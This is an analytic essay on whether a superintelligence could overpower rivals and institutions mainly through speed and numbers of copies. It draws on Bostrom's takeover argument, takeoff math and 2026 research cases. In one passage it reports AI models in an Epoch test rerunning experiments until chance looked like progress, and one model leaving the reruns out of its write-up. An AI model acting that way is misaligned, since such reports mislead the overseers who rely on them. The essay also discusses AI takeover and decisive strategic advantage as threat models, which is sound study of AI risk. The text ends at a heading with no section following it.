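# Could a superintelligence subvert competitors and institutions through speed and scale rather than raw intelligence alone?

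## What the question asks

Most arguments that an artificial intelligence could overpower people rest on its being cleverer than they are. A separate argument is that an AI might win by doing things that capable people already know how to do, but faster and in more places at once than anyone can respond to. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, offers a comparison with baking, in which a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. Any of these can ruin a competing bakery, so a rival that bakes around the clock and has enough shops can do it with ordinary cakes.

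The question is whether a very capable AI, directed by a person, company or state, could beat competitors and subvert institutions (courts, regulators, banks, elections) mainly by doing more work, faster, than they can. The answer matters partly because it affects when the danger arrives. Systems no smarter than a good professional might be enough if the danger comes from the quantity of work, rather than from ideas that only machines beyond human ability could have. The answer also affects which defences might work, since a fee, a delay or a larger staff may help against a large volume of ordinary work but would do little against a plan nobody had imagined.

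### Three forms of superintelligence

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary and defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not count, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing. The definition leaves open what produces the performance, and Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

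A speed superintelligence is a system that can do what a human mind can do, but faster by several factors of ten. Bostrom's example is an emulation, software that reproduces a particular human brain, running 10,000 times faster than the original. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup from a height of one metre, the emulation would have about an hour and a quarter, by its own clock, to watch it fall (Bostrom says several hours). The physical world would seem almost still to such a mind, so Bostrom expects it to prefer digital work. Waiting for a parcel, or for a clerk to sign a form, would take up far more thinking time for it than for anyone else.

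A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. This form is easier to picture, since companies, universities and countries are already modest collective intelligences. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, none smarter than Newton. With AI, the population would consist of copies, which are running instances of a model. Many copies can run at once from the same weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training.

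A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. Bostrom compares humans with elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees. Human brains have particular faculties, such as complex language, that these animals' brains lack, so slowness and small numbers do not fully explain what the animals cannot do. A mind with another faculty of that importance would be roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond them.

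These forms are good at different things, and Bostrom calls the tasks each can do well right away its direct reach. Speed suits tasks with many steps that must be done in order. Numbers suit tasks that split into parts or need many kinds of skill. Bostrom considers quality the most capable form, in a sense he admits is vague, because some problems may not split into parts and may need concepts that no human has had. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would.

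Indirect reach is what a form could build its way to, and on this measure Bostrom ranks all of them equal. Any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. (Humanity belongs in the same class, if it can eventually build a superintelligence at all. It would just take longer.)

This equality limits the question. An AI that starts with only speed and copies can use them to design a smarter AI, and whatever it wins after that, it wins partly by being smarter. "Speed and scale rather than intelligence" can therefore describe only the period before the extra work has produced greater intelligence. The question leaves a great deal to study if that period lasts years, but has little practical importance if it lasts a week.

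### What "raw intelligence" could mean

The phrase "raw intelligence alone" is hard to define. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes speed superintelligence, so under that definition there is almost no difference between winning by speed and winning by intelligence.

The trouble starts with the word "intelligence". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay on a forum of the effective altruism movement, finds three meanings of it in Bostrom's book:

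- the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that people perform
- a single measurable quantity, something like IQ
- skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends

The essay criticizes Bostrom for switching between different meanings of intelligence as his argument requires. A quick climb from human level to superintelligence is plausible if intelligence is a single quantity that can be used to increase itself. Mastery of everything from hacking to persuasion is plausible only if intelligence already means the full range of human abilities. Whether or not this objection defeats Bostrom's case, the answer to the question about speed and scale depends on which meaning is used. If intelligence is the range of tasks a system can do, a thousand copies of a competent AI are no more intelligent than one. If it is a single test score, whether speed counts as intelligence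 depends on whether the test has a time limit. If it is skill at planning, extra speed lets a system search through more possible plans, which blurs the distinction between thinking quickly and thinking well.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system roughly level with the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an example of such a group, the researchers imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence has to beat such groups reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit stops the imaginary experts from building a superintelligence and handing it the problem.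 The superintelligence may itself be a collective of millions of instances, and the researchers set the bar high partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins.

By that standard, a superintelligence is a system that outperforms a very large number of experts, so we cannot ask whether it would prevail by numbers or by intelligence. The same paper still draws a useful distinction between individual and collective capability. More instances of the same system would not make the individual model more intelligent, but they could staff a large organisation of digital workers that is collectively much more capable.

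In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, lists the properties of the "powerful AI" that raises civilisational concerns. He lists "pure intelligence", above that of a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, separately from speed and the capacity to run as millions of copies. But Amodei's AI has all of these properties together, so his description doesn't show what speed and copies would achieve without that level of intelligence.

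Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, first recaps what it calls the "standard" argument, in which an AI vastly smarter than people overpowers them with technology it invents. Karnofsky then supposes that AIs have only roughly human abilities, and argues that they would still be a civilisation-level problem if they came to outnumber us, command more resources and coordinate against us.

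That thought experiment suggests a workable test. When an AI gains on a rival through some feat, we can ask whether a large enough team of competent, well-organised people could have done the same with enough time. If so, speed and scale account for the gain. If no such team could have, because the feat depended on an idea people would not have found, the quality of the AI's thinking accounts for it.

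Speed and scale can't be separated cleanly from intelligence. Large human teams are seldom well organised, and what Bostrom calls a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, would avoid much of the difficulty such teams have in working together. That advantage is neither cleverness nor headcount. It seems fairest to count it under scale, since it needs no idea beyond human reach, but counting it as a kind of intelligence would not be wrong.

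### Who gives the instructions

The question is mainly about an AI that obeys its operator, meaning the person, company or state whose instructions it follows. But an AI that seems obedient may turn out to pursue its own ends, whatever its operator wants, and there may be many AIs serving competing operators.

Writers on AI risk make similar distinctions. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of fifty million geniuses appeared in a data centre. One worry is that the country might have hostile goals of its own. Another is that a dictator or a rogue company might have built it and might control it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, sorts risks by who the adversary is. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. In what the paper calls structural risks, harm comes from many agents interacting,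 with no single one at fault.

The DeepMind categories do not fit the obedient case perfectly. The paper defines misuse as something a user does against the developer's intent, but the operator with the earliest access to a new system, and the most computers to run it on, may well be the developer. If a company used its own AI against its competitors, it would not be acting against the developer's intent, so the definition would not cover it.

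Which arguments work also depends on the arrangement one has in mind. A common objection to AI takeover is that many companies and governments will have AI and will hold one another in check. Cold Takes replies that this balance does not help if the AIs collectively have goals different from ours and are willing to coordinate, because what matters then is all the AIs together against all the humans. This is a fair answer for AIs with their own goals, but it doesn't apply to obedient AIs, which remain as divided as the people who instruct them. In that case, a rival's AI is a real obstacle.

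Obedience alone does not make an AI safe, however. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a future in which alignment techniques, the methods for making an AI do what people intend, work well enough that it follows instructions and can systematically accomplish its users' goals. That success makes misuse possible. Safety researchers often want a system to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it from outside, but the paper points out that whoever can correct a system can also repurpose it.

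### The argument in five premises

The argument from speed and scale, as applied to an obedient AI, has five premises. They are reconstructed from Bostrom and later writers, none of whom presents the argument in quite this form.

1. AI can work far faster than people, and in far more copies.
2. Rivals and institutions have weaknesses whose main protection is the labour needed to exploit them.
3. An AI can work on many of these weaknesses at once, under one direction.
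4. The gains become lasting power before others respond.
5. The operator can direct the system and keep hold of it.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* also lays out Bostrom's argument as a list of premises. A single premise there covers everything between the arrival of superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. The list above divides that premise into several steps, for a case that depends less on intelligence. It also doesn't require world domination, since an operator who permanently captured one industry or one country's government would satisfy premise 4.

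Premise 2 is probably the least familiar. Many protections work by making an act tedious rather than impossible. A complaints office copes because most people with a grievance never write in, and a flaw in old software may go unnoticed because nobody has had the patience to read the code. These protections weaken as labour gets cheaper. Others don't depend on labour at all. If the law requires a judge's signature, the judge is no more likely to sign because ten thousand copies of an AI ask for it. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on how much of the world's protection relies on tedium, which is a question more about institutions and software than about AI.

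The words "under one direction" in premise 3 also matter. A million copies running errands for a million customers are ordinary economic activity. The same copies become a threat to a rival or a regulator when someone can direct them toward a common goal. That takes more than owning the computers, because someone has to divide the work and someone has to notice when parts of it go wrong.

All five premises have to hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 percent. But they are not independent, and one premise can make another more or less likely. Premise 1 supports premise 4, because a faster AI is more likely to make its gains before anyone responds. Premise 1 is also in some tension with premise 5, because speed and numbers make the work harder to supervise. An operator can read a day's work from ten copies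 but not from ten million. If the operator loses control of the AI, the other four premises may still be true, but the AI would then be pursuing its own ends and may overcome the operator too.

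## What speed and numbers can replace, and what they cannot

The first premise is that AI can work far faster than people and in far more copies. Published estimates support this, often with enormous numbers, but the number of copies is a poor measure of how much of a skilled person's work they could take over.

### How many copies, and how fast

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same computers to run many copies. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky used this to estimate the size of the workforce that the first human-level AI would provide. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each running copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for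 a year, a workforce equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs are adapted from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and both are very uncertain. Karnofsky's running cost is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same training figure, the answer drops to about 30 million copies. (Karnofsky notes that using central estimates throughout would raise the number, not lower it.)

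The copies counted in this arithmetic might not function as a workforce. A hospital that suddenly had a million extra doctors would not treat a million extra patients that day, because someone would have to assign the work and there would be no more beds or scanners than before. AI supervisors could do much of the managing, and research may be easier to divide up than medicine, so these limits would matter more for some uses than others. Even if only one copy in a hundred had something useful to do, three million would be busy, which is more than the number of people any private company employs.

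Amodei's January 2026 estimate has fewer copies but adds speed. He expects that the computers used for training could run millions of copies by around 2027, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at those speeds would match 10 to 100 million people, if the work could make use of them. The speed figure is loose, since the same essay later describes the copies as "hundreds of times faster" than humans but has them take only ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Amodei also warns that slow software or the slow physical world may hold the copies back.

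Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. Each year, computing per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. The product is about 11, which the researchers round down to 10. Another decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough in principle to run more AIs than there are people for each AI running today. In a more cautious case, investment stops growing and the cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold a year. A job that needs a billion dollars of computing now would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

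Cheaper computing might not mean more copies, though, because larger models could use up the extra capacity. In a contest such as cyber-defence, both sides would probably raise their spending together.

The same researchers list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power: fast input and output, fast internal processing, a large working memory, the ability to move between computers, perfect copying, and direct sharing of experience. Copying may matter most here, because a copy keeps everything the original has learned. A law firm that needs a hundred specialists in an obscure tax rule has to hire or train a hundred people, while an operator could train one AI, run a hundred copies for a week, and then switch them off.

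For now, buying more copies of a model is much easier than buying a faster one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model with an optional fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. A customer can pay for a hundred copies, but paying a hundred times as much doesn't buy one copy that thinks a hundred times faster.

### Why a crowd is not a fast mind

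Speed is usually more useful than numbers. Katja Grace points out in *Superintelligence 5* that when a task is split among a crowd, some effort is lost to communication, and no single member finishes any sooner. She suggests that a fast mind can therefore do anything a comparable crowd can, at least as well. A crowd brings different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could try those approaches one after another.

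Grace's example of looking up a fact, in which ten times the speed helps far more than ten searchers, holds only for some kinds of search. If a search always takes between eight and twelve minutes, the quickest of ten searchers will need a little over eight minutes on average, compared with ten for a searcher working alone. But if finding the fact is pure luck, with the same small chance in every minute, ten searchers are about ten times as fast as one. Numbers can replace speed when success is mostly luck, but hardly at all when each step needs the result of the one before.

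*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared two ways for a model to use a fixed budget of tokens, the chunks of text it reads and writes, on competitive programming problems. The model either kept refining its answer in one long line of work or made many separate attempts. The single line did better at every budget, scoring about 0.49 against 0.45 at 160,000 tokens. The gap is small, and the separate attempts finish much sooner because they run side by side. Combining the two methods worked best, and kept improving results after the single line had levelled off.

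Dividing up work also creates extra work. *SquidAgent* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, starts from the fact that a shared job takes as long as its slowest part. Dividing the job is worthwhile only if it saves more time than workers spend rediscovering what others already know and making their results fit together. Suppose a job has three parts that take 10, 10 and 40 minutes. One worker needs an hour, and three workers need 40 minutes plus the time to combine their results. If combining them takes more than 20 minutes, three workers are slower than one.

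The effect of very large numbers of workers is less clear. In the discussion below Grace's notes, one commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000 because the scientific community can't absorb most of what it produces. Another commenter, who had done experiments on graphene, thought that earlier scientists had done the easy experiments, and described each new one as much harder than the last. Neither offered data that would settle the question, but the two explanations have different consequences for AI. AI copies that share what they learn might largely avoid the problem if it comes from scientists being unable to keep up with one another's papers, but they would face the same hard problems as everyone else if the easy discoveries are gone.

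### The part that stays slow

Even a very fast mind has to wait for some things, such as a reply to a letter. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the slow steps in a job limit the benefit of speeding up the others. Engineers now write Amdahl's law as a formula:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on work that can be sped up, s is how many times faster that work gets done, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. For example, a job might take 100 days, with 90 days of desk work and 10 days of waiting for other people. If an AI does the desk work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 days. The waiting still takes 10 days, so the whole job takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would need the 10 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

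| Share of the job that speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | That share goes 100 times faster | Limit at infinite speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The two entries of 9.2 are exactly equal. If an AI does 90 percent of a job ten times faster, its operator gains as much by automating more steps, up to 99 percent of the job, as by making the AI another ten times faster.

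Nobody has good figures for f in most kinds of work. In June 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, took a first step toward estimating it for AI research. They listed more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it.

Amdahl's law is easy to overuse, because it limits how soon a single job with fixed steps can finish but puts much less of a limit on how many jobs can run at once. An operator with enough copies could start a thousand such jobs on the same day, and all of them will finish on the eleventh day if the people they wait for can handle that many. The operator might also find a way to do without the slow step.

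Some gains that look like speed come from better thinking. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models. Each person had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the more capable model, Fable 5, matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This 1.8-fold speed-up came from changing the model, not from adding copies.

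### Two hundred attempts

Numbers help most when a single success is enough. Suppose an operator makes 200 independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so the operator has about an 87 percent chance of at least one success without any improvement in skill.

Suppose each attempt also has a 1 percent chance of being noticed by someone who would object. By the same calculation, the chance that all 200 go unnoticed is 13 percent. If an attempt's chance of being noticed doesn't depend on whether it succeeds, the chance that at least one succeeds and none are noticed is only about 12 percent.

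How much this matters depends on what people can do once they notice. If they can't respond in time, the operator's chance of success stays at 87 percent. If the attempts come one after another, and people can stop the rest once they notice one, it drops to about 49 percent. A quick response is therefore a substantial defence even when no single attempt is likely to be noticed.

The 87 percent figure also depends on the attempts being independent, but attempts by copies of one model are not. The copies had the same training, so they tend to miss the same things. Suppose the 200 copies fall into ten groups of 20, and the copies in each group all succeed or fail together. That leaves only ten independent attempts, and the chance of success falls from 87 percent to just under 10. If all 200 succeed or fail together, it is 1 percent, the same as for one copy.

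Copies can be very alike in practice. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that could test hundreds of a model's research ideas in parallel and feed back the results. According to Stash's *Trend 6*, a digest that covers the paper, 51 of 128 sampled ideas were one of two stock solutions at the start, rising to 119 of 128 after researchers trained the model on the results. But an evolutionary search, which builds new ideas from earlier ones that scored well, beat human experts on both of the paper's research problems. So the sameness depends partly on how people use the copies. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether near-identical models can gain from working together as human groups do from their members' specialities.

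### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is probably the most striking success of scale so far. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000.

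According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached its answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. It took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verify it. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". This is plausible, since 130 billion tokens would cost $5.2 million at the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2.

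If every agent ran for the full 88 hours, together they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Each would have written around 40 tokens a second, perhaps ten times as fast as a person talks. That speed is near the bottom of Amodei's range, so most of the advantage over a human team came from the number of agents.

OpenAI's staff also encouraged the agents to explore different approaches. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. Staff later used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them. They moved agents to the work that looked most promising. Nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then took agents off other problems and put them on Navier–Stokes.

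The run is weaker evidence for the value of scale than the number of agents suggests. OpenAI used a new model that it calls significantly more capable than its GPT-6 Astra, and switched to a further-trained version partway through. It did not report how 10,000 copies of an older model would have done, or 100 copies of the new one with more time. The Euler result took only about 5,000 agent-hours, which suggests the quality of each agent mattered a lot.

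The agents also had human work to build on. Scientific American traces the idea of breaking the equations through the outside force to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, pursued that approach for about a year with the help of Anthropic's models, and in August they used it to prove a result about the Euler equations. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours, which it later connected to them, that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Even a rumour that a problem has a solution is useful when deciding where to send 10,000 agents. Credit is disputed. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

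People were already making progress on a closely related problem, so a large enough human team might well have reached the proof eventually. If so, the proof is an example of what speed and scale can achieve.

### When spending did not buy insight

AI models did much worse in a test at Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models each got 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still couldn't match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

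When they got stuck, both models reran near-identical experiments until random variation looked like progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Repeated attempts like these can mislead the operator. A worthless method with a 5 percent chance of looking good in one trial has a 64 percent chance of looking good at least once in twenty. Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing, so the researchers had to check the results themselves.

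The test covered one research problem and cost only thousands of dollars, so it doesn't show that 10,000 agents would have failed. But they would have produced many more false successes for someone to sort through.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar finding. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

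Agents make more progress on research when a score settles whether they have succeeded. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* used such a task, a race to train a small language model, with 153 runs by 18 models. Even on tasks like this, spending more may bring diminishing returns. METR (2026) proposes measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than agents. For a related contest, METR estimates that people can improve the result by another 1 percent for very roughly $2,500 of labour, so agents that need more than that for the same gain are past their horizon.

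Most paid work has no automatic score. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. An agent passes if its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3 percent.

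More copies could not easily have produced that rise. A thousand copies of the best agent from 2025 would have made a thousand versions of each project, most of them unacceptable, and somebody would have had to look through them.

Checking the AI's attempts takes a lot of human time. Mazeika and colleagues had people judge the work because automated systems couldn't do it well enough, and detailed checklists let through work that fell below professional standards. Suppose a client needs an hour to judge each attempt, and each has an independent 41 percent chance of being acceptable. The client will spend 2.4 hours on average to find an acceptable one. If the work once took 11.5 hours, the speed-up can't exceed about five, even if the AI works instantly.

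The index also leaves out work that requires dealing with people or waiting to see whether something has worked. Under Amdahl's law, these slow steps limit how much faster the whole job can be done, so 41.3 percent probably overstates AI's ability to do remote work in general. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

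### Cheap and reliable checks

The main difference between these cases is how easily someone can check an answer. A proof in Lean may be hard to find, but a computer can check it in hours or less and will give the same verdict every time. Nearly all of the 10,000 agents could be wrong nearly all the time, because one correct proof was enough and nobody had to read the rest. Epoch's task was also scored automatically, but the score varied with luck, so repeated attempts could produce a false success. A person had to review each of the freelance projects.

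Being able to check whether a plan works is not enough if there are too many plans to try. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. If each extra step in a plan doubles the number of options, a thousand times as many copies can search plans that are only ten steps longer. To get further, the system needs better judgment about where to look, which it can't get by adding copies that lack that judgment.

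How well results can be checked also affects whether many fast copies of an AI can build a smarter one. If they did, speed and numbers would no longer matter separately from intelligence. The same researchers warn that self-improvement may stall unless methods for evaluating AI improve as fast as the AI does. Epoch's result is a small example, since models that mistake luck for progress can't reliably improve their successors.

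An operator trying to beat a rival or subvert an institution would face some tasks with results that are easy to check and others with results that are hard to check. Copies can test thousands of versions of a program overnight and see which ones run. It is much harder to check whether a strategy will leave a company in control of its market in five years, and the company may get only one try. A rival who notices a failed attempt can also prepare for the next one, whereas the Navier–Stokes equations stayed the same however many agents failed to solve them.

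## What Bostrom's Superintelligence argues about gaining power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that one AI project might get so far ahead that nothing its rivals did would matter, even if they adapted. Chapter 4 explains why an AI might improve very quickly, chapter 5 why the fastest project might leave the others behind, and chapter 6 what the winner could then do. Chapter 2 considers whether better networks could produce superintelligence, and chapter 10 covers AIs that do only what people ask of them.

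Bostrom writes mostly about an AI with goals of its own. Only some steps of his argument apply equally well to an obedient AI.

### Networks and the missing ingredient

Writing, printing and the internet have made humanity more capable as a group. In chapter 2 (pages 48 to 51), Bostrom thinks better networks and organisations might produce a weak form of superintelligence in the long run, but he expects them mainly to help people solve problems, including how to build AI.

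Bostrom also considers whether the internet might "wake up". He agrees that machine intelligence is too hard to appear by accident. In a more plausible version, people spend many years improving search engines, data formats, software agents and the protocols that connect them. The network could end up with everything it needs for explosive growth except one crucial ingredient, and "blaze up with superintelligence" when that is added. Bostrom says this scenario converges with the ordinary path through AI. The missing ingredient is presumably a good enough AI, so connection alone isn't enough.

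On pages 98 and 99 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists trends that might help an AI gain control, such as cloud computing, drones and electronic payments. An AI could perhaps acquire such assets at digital speed, but he doubts that any of these trends makes a difference in the end, writing that "a superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands." A reader might sum up the book's view as "leverage in connected systems", meaning that an AI could do a lot with a little because so much of the world runs on networks. Bostrom doesn't use that phrase in his chapters on gaining power, and these two pages are the closest he comes to the idea.

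The argument from speed and scale depends more on a connected world than Bostrom's argument does. An AI that relies on a huge volume of ordinary work needs a huge number of places to do it, while a sufficiently brilliant AI might manage with a single human helper.

### How a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination (p. 78). A project with such an advantage could use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, or a set of global norms that includes effective means of enforcement. Any of these could solve any major problem of global coordination.

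Bostrom argues that whether the leading project gains a decisive advantage depends largely on how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, a period he calls the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another one starts. If it lasts months or a few years, Bostrom thinks it could go either way. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate.

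Bostrom's example on page 82 shows how a modest lead might be enough. In it, the takeoff lasts a year and the leading project starts six months before the next one. An AI takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its improvement, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, while the second project doesn't reach its crossover until month 15.

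The lead has to be longer than the time from crossover to finish, which is three months in this example. A project only two months behind would pass its own crossover in month 11 and finish in month 14, so the leader would have much less time to shut it out.

Bostrom compares this with six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite. The follower trailed by very roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Five of these gaps are longer than three months, so most of the leaders would have won a race like the one in his example. If the final sprint took two years, only three would have won. We can't tell from these gaps whether a leader would win without estimating how steep the end of the takeoff is.

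Followers can also catch up by copying. Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible encourages others to try it, just as the rumour about the prize problems encouraged OpenAI. The leader may also face taxes, expropriation or an antitrust case. But copying gets harder when the gap is large. Bostrom compares the follower to a racing cyclist who has dropped so far back that the riders ahead no longer shelter him from the wind.

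An AI might also keep secrets better than a human organisation, because its parts need not have interests of their own and it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach. Bostrom adds that bureaucracy and leaks would presumably still limit a project's growth for as long as humans operate it (p. 79). An obedient AI has human operators by definition, so its project would still have some of these problems.

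### Why the final sprint might be fast

The argument for a steep finish rests on a simple formula from page 65:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom then works through an example in which recalcitrance falls as the AI gets better, in proportion to 1/I, where I is the AI's intelligence. At first people do nearly all the work, at a constant rate c, so

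dI/dt = c / (1/I) = cI

This is ordinary exponential growth, and Bostrom sets the doubling time at 18 months. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much effort as the people do. Total effort is now c + I, and

dI/dt = (c + I)I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the AI becomes a thousand times more capable in just under 18 months. Under the equation, intelligence becomes infinite at exactly 18 months, though physical limits would prevent this. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration, since nobody knows how recalcitrance would behave.

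Speed and copying count as optimisation power in Bostrom's formula, because a million copies working on AI design put in a lot of effort. Ideas matter more to recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. If the remaining problems need an insight that none of the copies has, recalcitrance rises and the extra effort achieves little. Bostrom describes the AI in his example as having become a speed superintelligence, so self-improvement may consist largely of getting faster.

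Effort may count for less than the formula implies. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) reports that Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds its progress. The formula also treats intelligence as a single number, an assumption that *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* disputes. A commenter replied that an AI could work on several separate abilities at once. Copies would help, since an operator could assign a different group of them to each ability.

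### Six superpowers

In chapter 6, Bostrom lists six tasks that matter for gaining power and says a system has a "superpower" if it is good enough at one of them.

| Superpower | What the AI does well | Whom it has to outdo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI, including itself | The rest of the world combined |
| Strategizing | Planning for distant goals against opposition | Strategic rivals |
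| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | The people it wants to influence |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Computer security experts |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | The rest of the world combined |
| Economic productivity | Doing intellectual work that earns money | The rest of the world combined |

In *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter, Grace describes all six superpowers as exceeding the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. On page 104, Bostrom applies that test explicitly to only three of them. For the other three, strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, he compares the AI with the people it is up against. He also says that only one agent can have a given superpower at a time.

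The difference matters for an AI that has only speed and numbers, because copies can supply the enormous amount of work needed to outproduce the rest of the world, but out-planning a rival may take very little work and a great deal of judgment. Bostrom suggests on page 93 that a large enough collection of human-like minds might have the economic productivity superpower but lack the strategizing one. This is probably the closest he comes to directly answering the question about speed and scale. He also suggests on page 58 that some strategic problems may be beyond any loosely organised collective.

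On this view, having many AIs could make an operator extremely rich without giving it a plan for what to do next. This may not be much of a handicap, because the operator's rivals also have to rely on human strategy or on AIs of similar quality, and a mediocre plan backed by overwhelming resources can beat a good one.

But wealth is useful only while other people honour it, and an AI that makes money by trading shares depends on a market that other people can close. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* worried that such an AI could gather trillions of dollars and give its masters significant power. Another thought the world would sooner shut down its stock markets and make anyone buying shares turn up in person and sign a piece of paper. That would be expensive, and governments might do it too late.

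Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases: pre-criticality, recursive self-improvement, covert preparation and overt implementation. The AI is strongly superintelligent by the end of the self-improvement phase, before it makes any bid for power. In this scenario, an AI that stayed at the level of a competent professional would never reach the later phases, however many copies it had.

Bostrom therefore relies heavily on speed and copying early in his argument, to help explain why an AI might improve so fast and gain a large lead. Later, he relies mostly on quality of thought to explain why nobody could stop it. Someone who argues from speed and scale instead has to explain this another way.

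### Why people might hold back

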